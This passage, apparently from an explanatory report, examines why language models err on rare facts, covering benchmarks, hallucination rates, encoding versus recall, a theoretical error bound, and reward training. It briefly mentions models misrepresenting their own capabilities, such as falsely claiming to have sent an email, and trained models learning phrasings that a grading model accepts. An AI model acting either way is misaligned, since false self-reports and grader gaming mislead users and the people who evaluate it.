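The 52.4% is not an accuracy rate in the usual sense, because a model can answer a question correctly and still have only partial recall on ElephantBench. For example, 26 August is a correct answer for Mother Teresa's birthday, but a model that gives only that date has partial recall because some sources treat 27 August, the day she was baptised, as her true birthday.

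The failure rates of 2% to 3% are closer to what one would want to know about obscure facts, but they are probably so low more because of the questions than because of the models. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, which excludes facts that appear only on one neglected page. A model needs just one of the two answers to avoid failure. Many of the subjects are also famous. The dataset page for *Blind Men and the Elephant*, for example, includes the date of the 2012 attack on the American consulate in Benghazi. For each of the 1,094 questions, at least one of the 32 models recalled an accepted answer.

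Averaged over all 32 models, including the very small ones, about 32% of responses about government and civic affairs failed, as did about 32% of those about consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that facts such as vote counts and product prices may appear less often in training than famous people and events do. Their study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so how those models perform on neglected pages remains an open question.

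### What search changes

All the figures so far come from models working from memory. With search, the leading models do very well even on questions whose answers are hard to find. On BrowseComp, which tests that skill, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from the developer's own launch page, and each is the model's best at any effort setting. The difference between Fable 5.1's 68% and Astra's 91.5% shouldn't be credited to search, because the two tests use different questions.

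*LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without search on the same little-known subjects. Models given the right documents were highly accurate. Retrieving more documents per question didn't help by itself, and the researchers conclude that systems need to filter out irrelevant ones.

Memory still matters when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model often has to recognize an acronym before it can search for it efficiently, and that a model that is poor at detecting gaps in its knowledge may fail to search when it needs to. A chatbot that mistakes PGGB for a mathematical term may not look it up, and might look in the wrong place if it did.

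### Ordinary prompts

Hardly anyone asks ChatGPT about the heating value of coal coke. OpenAI has also measured errors on thousands of prompts that imitate real conversations, using a grading model with web access. The news site Aigazine reported these results from the system card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
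| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ because a response usually contains several claims. If errors were independent and all major, a response with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, would contain at least one error 1 − 0.992⁷ = 5.5% of the time, close to the 5.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 did worse than the earlier GPT-5 on both measures.

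Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gave an earlier figure for GPT-5, reporting that 9.6% of its claims were incorrect at launch, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The later 0.8% figure comes from a different system card and a different variant of the model, so the drop doesn't show progress over a few months. Such figures also depend on whether the model can search, which is another reason they aren't directly comparable with closed-book scores.

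Public figures for newer models are harder to interpret. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Flagged conversations aren't representative of ordinary use, and a relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, where lower is better. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, such as by falsely claiming it can send an email, rather than how often it is wrong about obscure facts. The page's text describes an evaluation in which Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio between the two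 scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations, including this benchmark.

A model that gets 22% of a hard test wrong can still answer nearly all everyday questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that error rates on the company's safety tests don't represent average use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. An AA-Omniscience error rate overstates the chance that a chatbot's next answer is false, probably by a lot.

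An average over ordinary prompts gives almost no weight to rare facts, because so few prompts involve them. Suppose 2% of the claims in everyday answers concern rare facts. If a model got 40% of those wrong, they would add only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8 percentage points to its overall error rate. GPT-5.2's entire error rate on ordinary prompts is 0.8%. That is good news for users, but under this assumption it is compatible with an error rate on rare facts anywhere from zero to 40%.

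### Errors that belong to the test

Some answers are marked wrong only because the question is ambiguous. For example, several films are called *The Return*, so if a question asks who directed it, a grader with only one name on file will reject the directors of the others. Xion and colleagues found that between 8% and 30% of the questions about little-known subjects in three popular test sets (PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA) use a name shared by more than one thing. After they added details to identify the intended subject, models' accuracy rose by up to 24.7%.

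Other estimates of how many questions have more than one valid answer vary a great deal with the method. *A²Search* (2025) had several models with search answer each question repeatedly, then used a program to check whether evidence supported answers other than the official one. By this rough measure, 14.7% of the questions in PopQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions and 7.0% in TriviaQA have another valid answer. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) looked for every plausible answer to questions from an open version of Natural Questions and judged more than half of them ambiguous. *A²Search* probably misses some valid answers because it can find only those that a model happens to produce, while *AmbigQA* includes interpretations of the questions that few people would have in mind.

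Flawed test questions matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the questions in a test have a second valid answer that the grader rejects, and a model gives that answer half the time. This adds 5 percentage points to its measured error rate. If the measured rate is 50%, the true rate is 45%, a small difference, but if the measured rate is 8%, the true rate is 3%, and most of the apparent errors are valid answers that the grader rejected.

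The program that writes questions for AA-Omniscience is meant to catch such problems. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Artificial Analysis still had to correct some ambiguous and mistaken questions for version 1.1. When sources disagree, ElephantBench accepts both answers. Adding detail wouldn't help there, because the question already identifies the right person and the sources still disagree about her birthday.

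### When a test becomes a target

Developers choose between models partly by their test scores, so the questions used to measure accuracy become graded questions, at least indirectly. Scores on a well-known test can also rise because its questions and answers appear in pretraining text, or because a developer trains a model on similar questions. A developer can also run the same model under several conditions and publish the best result, which Fortune calls "benchmaxxing". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to saturate tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

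Developers have an obvious incentive to raise their scores on AA-Omniscience, because it accounts for 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models (10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate). The rise in accuracy from 39% to 67% within a year could come from better models, developers' attention to this kind of question, or both. If that attention explains much of the rise, the same models may have improved far less on facts that nobody tests.

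There is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that models memorized the published questions. Version 1.1 removed the 600 published questions and many of the easiest ones, yet Fable 5.1 scored 68% on it, compared with 67% on the original. Corrections to bad questions and a change of grading model may have raised the new score, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the score clearly didn't depend on those 600 questions.

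Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, which shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole set. The comparison is a weak test of memorization, because it was made at the launch of version 1.1, when the public questions had just been released and no developer had had time to train on them. A similar comparison in a year would be a better test.

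Keeping test questions private prevents a developer from training on the exact answers, but the developer can still train on the same 42 topics or choose the model with the best published score. A private test therefore measures the accuracy of ungraded answers better than a public one does, but it is still not ideal.

Another approach is to use no fixed questions. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked the claims. For GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, 74.7% of the claims about subjects in Wikipedia were verifiably true. Some of the rest may be true but hard to verify. Leading models score above 90% on popular exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but writing an article is a different task from answering a question, because the model has to decide which claims to make. Saeed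 and Razniewski think that fixed questions favour facts that are easy for test writers to find. The claims in the articles cover many details that no test writer would think of asking about, and a developer can't prepare for this test by collecting the answers.

Researchers can also measure ungraded answers by writing new questions and testing them on models that already exist. ElephantBench did this in August 2026, so its questions can't have influenced the choice or training of the 32 models it tested, though a developer may have rewarded answers to other questions about the same facts. The questions are now public, so researchers can't be as sure about later models. But Pan and colleagues' method works on any collection of web pages, and researchers could use it to write new questions after each major release. To reach truly obscure facts, they would also have to stop requiring that a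 source like Wikipedia confirm each answer, and find another way to verify it.

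## Why are rare facts the ones that models get wrong?

Models get rare facts wrong for two main reasons. Either the model never stored the fact, because it appeared too rarely in the training data or not at all, or the model stored it but fails to recall it when asked. Early researchers mostly blamed missing facts, but more recent tests suggest that failed recall is now the bigger problem in leading models, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

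### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

The simplest explanation is that models learn a fact better when more documents contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models that are now several generations old. Their method requires the training text, which the developers of today's leading models keep private, so outsiders can't repeat the test on those models.

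The researchers used a program to find the people, places and things named in each training document. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace, so the researchers checked a sample. For each of 300 trivia questions, they read one of the counted documents. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. So of ten counted documents, probably only three or four give the answer.

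Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this version of BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest version, which had 560 million weights.

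Kandpal and colleagues also counted every document that mentions a question's subject, whether or not it mentions the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, this count didn't predict accuracy. Models were no more likely to get these rare facts right when the subject was mentioned often.

### Testing whether frequency is the cause

Difficulties in the questions themselves, such as awkward wording, do not seem to explain why models get rare facts wrong. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models given the right paragraph showed roughly the same trend.

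The researchers then tested causation by deleting documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, picked 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of those questions, about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on the rest and compared the two models on the chosen questions.

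The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models hardly differed on questions about the rarest facts, because even the first model got most of those wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that frequency matters for common facts, but only indirect evidence about rare ones. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a little of its decline.

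Kandpal and colleagues doubted that bigger models would fix the problem. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people, more than five million times as many as BLOOM had. They did not expect more text to help much either, because facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in others. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the counts of relevant documents ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

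The forecast about size has not held up. Leading models have far fewer than 10¹⁸ weights, yet they have stored nearly all the facts in a recent test built from Wikipedia, including most of those from its least-read pages. The forecast extended a straight line fitted to a single family of models trained on the same text, so it couldn't account for better data and training methods.

### Why missing facts become wrong answers

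Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes a model towards wrong answers rather than responses such as "I don't know", even if every training document is true. Their proof shows that writing a valid response is harder than judging whether a response is valid, because a model that writes only valid responses has in effect rejected all the invalid ones it could have written.

To make this precise, they turn the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of responses in each. The judge takes a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, which contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. It accepts an item if the model would write it with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

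err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_judge is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. For the responses that the judge would accept, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training source.

The factor of two covers both kinds of mistake the judge can make:

- **Accepting an error.** The errors share half the test equally, so each makes up 1 ÷ (2|E|) of it. The judge accepts an error only if the model would write it with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, which is twice as much. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.
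- **Rejecting a valid response.** Suppose the valid responses that the judge rejects make up 60% of the training source. They then make up 30% of the test. If δ is close to zero, the model also gives about 60% of its probability to responses that the judge rejects. The valid ones among them can't account for much of this, because each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|, or |V| ÷ |E| for all of them together. Nearly all of the 60% must go to errors, which is twice the judge's 30%.

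For example, suppose a model has never come across a particular person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is wrong only about the true birthday, but that date makes up half the test, so err_judge is 0.5. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

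The bound is much less useful when a question has few possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V| ÷ |E| equals 1, which is normally enough to cancel the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

### Estimating what a model has never come across

The theorem becomes more concrete for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where the right answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Birthdays come close, since a person's name reveals almost nothing about the day they were born. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't account for questions or for answers such as "I don't know".

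Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, devised by Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. If we pick one of the 10,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The mention we picked is just like a new one arriving after the other 9,999, so the chance that a new mention is of someone whose birthday is not in the training text is also about 20%.

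If the model gives a date for someone whose birthday it never came across, it will be right about once in 365 times. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, the model will get at least about 0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9% of the questions wrong. It may well do worse, because it can also forget or confuse dates it did come across.

The full theorem takes account of bad luck in which mentions happen to end up in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%:

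err ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that concern a question answered only once, which is 20% in the example. With only 10,000 training examples, the third term is about 0.90, much larger than 0.20, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate and the 20% is just an estimate. If s stays at 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

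Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that remembers every date it has come across, including those that appeared only once. With enough training examples, its error rate is about 20% too, and all its errors are about people whose birthdays the text never gave. The proof uses the 2,000 people who appear once only to estimate how often questions will be about people who don't appear at all, so it doesn't show that models get wrong the facts that appear once.

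Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has never come across a composer may still correctly guess the composer's country from the surname, and a church's style narrows down the century it was built in. Such clues can lower the error rate below the bound for arbitrary facts, though they seldom reveal an exact year. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support the predicted relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

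The 20% also depends on which questions people ask. The error rate will be lower than the theorem's estimate if they ask mainly about celebrities, and much higher if they ask mainly about their great-grandparents. The theorem applies when people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text, so it gives no direct estimate for questions that hardly anyone asks.

### How abstention escapes the bound

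A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never writes a falsehood. The theorem allows this because it subtracts δ from the lower bound on the error rate. Suppose that 90% of the training examples about people's birthdays give a date, and the other 10% state that the date is unknown. A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, compared with 10% in the text, so δ is 0.9. The judge accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, including the correct one, so err_judge is 0.45. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero and therefore allows an error rate of zero.

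Pretraining discourages a model like this, because the model would give almost no probability to the dates in 90% of the examples and so have a very high loss. Kalai and colleagues show more generally why δ should be small after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all the responses above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If δ isn't zero, some factor slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

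Post-training has no such constraint, so it can teach a model to abstain far more often than abstentions appear in its training text. This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. They give the example of a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstains whenever neither applies. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B avoids wrong answers in much the same way, by declining nearly every specialist question.

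Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model that never hallucinates must be poorly calibrated. This is true only in their sense of calibration, because δ compares the model's responses with its training text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the usual sense.

The bound is also only a minimum. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts that appear so often. But they have often invented books and articles, even though a real title usually appears on several websites. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Another possible explanation is that the model has stored the title but can't retrieve it when asked an ordinary question.

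### Stored, but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this second explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They asked whether a model that fails to answer a question hasn't stored the fact (an empty shelf) or has stored it but can't retrieve it (a lost key). An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, because the answer is wrong either way.

The researchers built the WikiProfile test from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, using a program to pick out facts that a reader couldn't easily guess, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. After strict filtering, 2,150 facts remained, and the test has ten questions about each. The researchers asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times, both with and without thinking (working through a problem in writing before answering), and collected more than four million responses.

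They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in a setting like the one where it probably learned it. To test this, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The model passed if more than half of its gradable responses were correct in either version. They turned thinking off for this part so the model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

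For *recall*, the model answered four questions about each fact without seeing the original text. Two asked for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, such as the club where Oasis first played, and two asked the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club. To pass, the model had to answer each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts.

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and still failed on 11–12% with thinking. So most of these errors involved facts the models had stored.

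Calderon and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's results on the fifth of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages with its results on the fifth from the least-viewed pages. The last row below is the row above it plus the improvement from thinking.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, out of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
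| Recalled with thinking, out of those encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |

On the least-viewed pages, the model had encoded 94.5% of the facts and recalled 63.3% of those without thinking, or about 60% of the total. Another 35% or so were encoded but not recalled, and only 5.5% were not encoded at all. For rare facts of this kind, recall failures therefore outnumber missing facts by roughly six to one.

### How large is the recall problem?

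The definitions make recall look harder than encoding. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but counts as able to recall it only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 72% of the time (0.92⁴), which would count as a 28% recall failure rate. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the rest, so the effect is smaller.

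The problem remains under a more lenient definition. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when they reversed it, so it failed to recall about 17% even in the easier direction. A user who asks one plain question will see fewer failures than the headline figures suggest, but still many.

The share of facts that models encode could also be somewhat lower than 95–98%, because a hundred words of context may sometimes let a model guess a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but the programs they used to identify them may have made mistakes.

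The reverse questions are among the best evidence that models store facts they often fail to recall. Models often couldn't produce the answers to these questions. If a model had learned the link only from Oasis to the Boardwalk, it should also struggle to pick Oasis from a list of bands when asked who first played there. But in multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

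Rewording was much less of an obstacle. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. These tests compare results across many facts, so a model may still answer one version of a question and fail the other, as the models in *Hallucination-R1* did.

Small models more often get facts wrong because they never encoded them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, recall accounted for more of their failures, and these recall failures peaked at 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. Increasing a model's size evidently improves encoding faster than recall.

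Kandpal and colleagues measured only whether answers were right or wrong, so the low accuracy they found on rare facts could have come from a failure to encode the facts or a failure to recall them, although BLOOM had probably failed to encode many of them. Frequency may also help recall. A fact found in a thousand documents appears in many contexts and in both directions, while a fact from one document comes with only one context. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall still depends on the context in which the model learned the fact, which would make rare facts the hardest to retrieve.

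Post-training may cause some of the failures. After Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places, it got some facts about real cities wrong. The training probably made competing answers more likely rather than erasing all of those facts.

### Hidden knowledge

Work on models' internal states supports the same conclusion. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found signs of what researchers call hidden knowledge, facts that the models had encoded but never produced.

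Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context could bring out some hidden knowledge. Their own test does this when it supplies the Wikipedia passage, and it needs no classifier trained on labelled answers. But *Inside-Out* used different models and questions, so it is unknown whether a suitable passage would have drawn out the missing answers in that study.

This matters for ungraded questions because a model that learns better recall elsewhere could then retrieve facts it has already encoded. On the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, perfect recall could raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by about 35 percentage points when it answers without thinking.

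### Why thinking helps with simple facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that when models think before answering factual questions, such as where a band first played, they can reach correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. Why thinking helps here is less obvious than in mathematics, where a problem takes several steps.

In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts that the models hadn't encoded, the figure was only 5–20%. The researchers considered three explanations:

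- Thinking makes responses more varied, so one of several attempts is more likely to be right.
- It lets the model infer the answer from other facts.
- It helps the model find a fact that it has already stored.

They rejected greater variety as the main cause because the models gave the right answer more consistently with thinking. Inference is harder to rule out. A model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference too would work better on encoded facts. But most of these facts can't be inferred from others, so help with retrieval is the more natural explanation. Calderon and colleagues compare failing to retrieve an encoded fact to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

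*Thinking to Recall* identifies two ways this could work. The extra text gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The model can also write down related facts that were missing from the question, which make the right answer more likely. For example, it might first write that Oasis came from Manchester, which would raise the probability that it names a Manchester club.

The related facts that a model generates while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues showed that when they are, the final answer is also more likely to be false. Selecting reasoning traces in which every factual statement was true improved accuracy.

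Thinking helped Gemini 3 Pro more on the least-viewed Wikipedia pages (20.1 percentage points) than on the most-viewed ones (11.3). But a model that has hardly come across a subject has few true facts to write down about it, and may invent some. If the subject is obscure enough, thinking could start to produce a well-argued wrong answer instead of a right one. WikiProfile shows no sign of this, though even its rarest subjects have a Wikipedia page.

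Models also don't do their best thinking about factual questions by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) showed this by comparing four models on two older sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It also showed that reinforcement learning can teach models to do better.

### How obscure is a little-read Wikipedia page?

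Calderon and colleagues caution, with good reason, that their results may not apply beyond Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts.

A subject that few people read about isn't necessarily rare in the training text. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in pretraining, and many other websites copy it. Unlike a parish newsletter, a Wikipedia page with a handful of readers a month may still have appeared in the training text many times.

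The filtering favoured well-documented facts too. Calderon and colleagues used Google Search to check that each question had one clear answer, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed. Fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates passed. A fact that appears only in the minutes of a town meeting would have had little chance of passing.

The older experiments also don't cover very obscure facts. Most of the trivia questions in the study by Kandpal and colleagues concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. They discarded questions with no relevant documents because they assumed their program had made a mistake. AA-Omniscience does include more specialized facts, but it doesn't test whether a model has encoded them. Claude Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32% of its questions correctly, and those failures could involve facts the model encoded but couldn't recall, facts it never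 encoded, or a mixture.

Failures to encode a fact probably become more common again as facts get rarer. Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate already falls by five percentage points between the most-viewed and least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and the drop is much larger for small models such as Gemma 3 with four billion weights. A large model may encode facts from a parish newsletter about as poorly as a small model encodes facts from a little-read Wikipedia page. If the newsletter never entered the training text, or a quality filter removed it, the model has nothing to recall.

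Researchers could find out where this happens by measuring encoding and recall separately for facts that appear once, ten times or a thousand times in a model's training data. An open model with published training data would be best, because researchers could count the documents that contain each fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did. They could try the method behind WikiProfile, which is almost fully automatic and which Calderon and colleagues think may work on other collections of text.

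## Does rewarding some answers improve others?

Rewarding a model for correct answers to some factual questions usually makes it more accurate on other factual questions, even ones about different facts. The gains are largest when the other questions resemble the rewarded ones, and small or absent on the hardest sets of obscure facts. Rewarding a model for mathematics and code has mixed effects on factual accuracy, and some kinds of training clearly reduce it.

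### Rewarding some facts and testing others

Leading models have encoded many of the facts they get wrong, so training could raise accuracy just by improving recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward does this in *Beyond Reasoning*. They rewarded three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights for answering factual questions correctly from memory, then asked them about different facts.

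The models had to give one short answer without thinking first, so that better reasoning couldn't explain a gain. For each training question, the model wrote five answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each one with the official answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the five. Training made eight passes over as many as 10,000 questions.

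A gain on the test would mean little if some test questions were reworded training questions. The researchers therefore found the training questions most similar to each test question, and dropped the test question if Qwen2.5-72B judged that any of them concerned the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

The table gives each model's accuracy before and after training on other questions from the same set.

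| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |

Every model improved on the first three sets, but there was no consistent gain on SimpleQA. Larger models improved too, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

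Leaving SimpleQA aside, training Qwen2.5-7B on any one set also raised its accuracy on each of the others, again after the researchers had removed shared facts. The sets differ in subject matter and phrasing, so the model can't have learned only the style of one set.

Simpler methods improved accuracy much less on Natural Questions. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the official answers, it soon learned the training questions, but its accuracy on the test questions rose only to 23.7%. Asking the original model each question 32 times and taking the most common answer helped very little.

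### Which wrong answers the training repaired

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each model had originally missed and had the untrained model answer each of them 128 times. The more often the right answer turned up, the more likely the trained model was to give it. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Right answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of these questions answered correctly after training |
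|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The model may have had a small chance of giving even the answers in the first row. A model with a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt has a 28% chance of never giving it in 128 attempts (0.99¹²⁸).

The researchers also counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in a given number of attempts. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. When both had 256 attempts, the difference was much smaller. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already give, but only rarely.

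This suggests that training improved access to stored facts rather than adding new ones. The rewards can't have supplied the missing facts, because none of the rewards depended on them. Rewarding a model for correctly saying who wrote a novel doesn't teach it where a battle took place. More plausibly, the gradients for different facts overlap, so practice in retrieving one helps with another.

A rare right answer can also be a lucky guess, though. A model that picks at random from 50 countries each time has a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 128 attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their count can't prove whether a model has stored a fact. But if the model were only guessing at random, training couldn't favour the right country over the other 49 unless the model learned which countries are common answers.

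### Why the hardest questions taught the most

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how often the untrained model got them right in 128 attempts, and trained separate models on equal-sized samples from each group. Questions the model had never answered correctly made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain on average. Training on questions it had answered correctly 3 to 64 times produced 70%, and training on those it had answered correctly at least 65 times produced 31%.

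The model can learn from a question it almost always gets wrong, although it learns nothing on a pass where all five answers are wrong. It gives five answers on each of eight passes, and a right answer with a probability of 1% has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in those 40 attempts. A right answer has a large effect when the other four are wrong, because its reward is 0.8 above the average of 0.2. If four of the five are right, each is only 0.2 above the average of 0.8. The training method also divides these differences by the spread of the five rewards, which is the same in both cases.

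SimpleQA was apparently too hard even for this method. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method needs questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. Small models have probably never encoded most of the facts in SimpleQA.

### How much of the gain is better recall?

Some of the measured gain may come from the grading. Human reviewers checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and accepted 56 and 64 of them, a gain of 8 points. Qwen2.5-72B, the grading model, accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14 points. It never accepted an answer that the reviewers rejected, so the trained models evidently hadn't learned to get wrong answers accepted. But it wrongly rejected 11 right answers from before training and 5 from after, which suggests that the models also learned to phrase right answers in a way it would accept. With so few answers, the size of this effect is very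 uncertain.

Better guessing may account for another part of the improvement. The researchers treated questions with the same answer but different subjects as separate facts. If many training questions ask for people's occupations and "politician" is often right, a model could learn to answer "politician" and do better on the test without recalling anything. This may matter most for PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the official answers raised its PopQA accuracy to 22.1%, close to the 22.3% it reached with reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning did far better than fine-tuning. Common answers can't easily explain that gap, because a fine-tuned model would learn them too.

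The prompt required an answer, so the experiment can't show whether reward makes a model guess when it would otherwise have abstained. The models were also much less capable than today's best models, which encode far more facts and usually reason before answering. The experiment rewarded and tested the same kind of short factual question, which is the case where any benefit would spread most easily.

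### Rewarding recall in models that think

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt studied whether models that think before answering leave less room for improvement. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 60.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly when it thought as usual, but 45.2% when the researchers forced it to skip its thinking.

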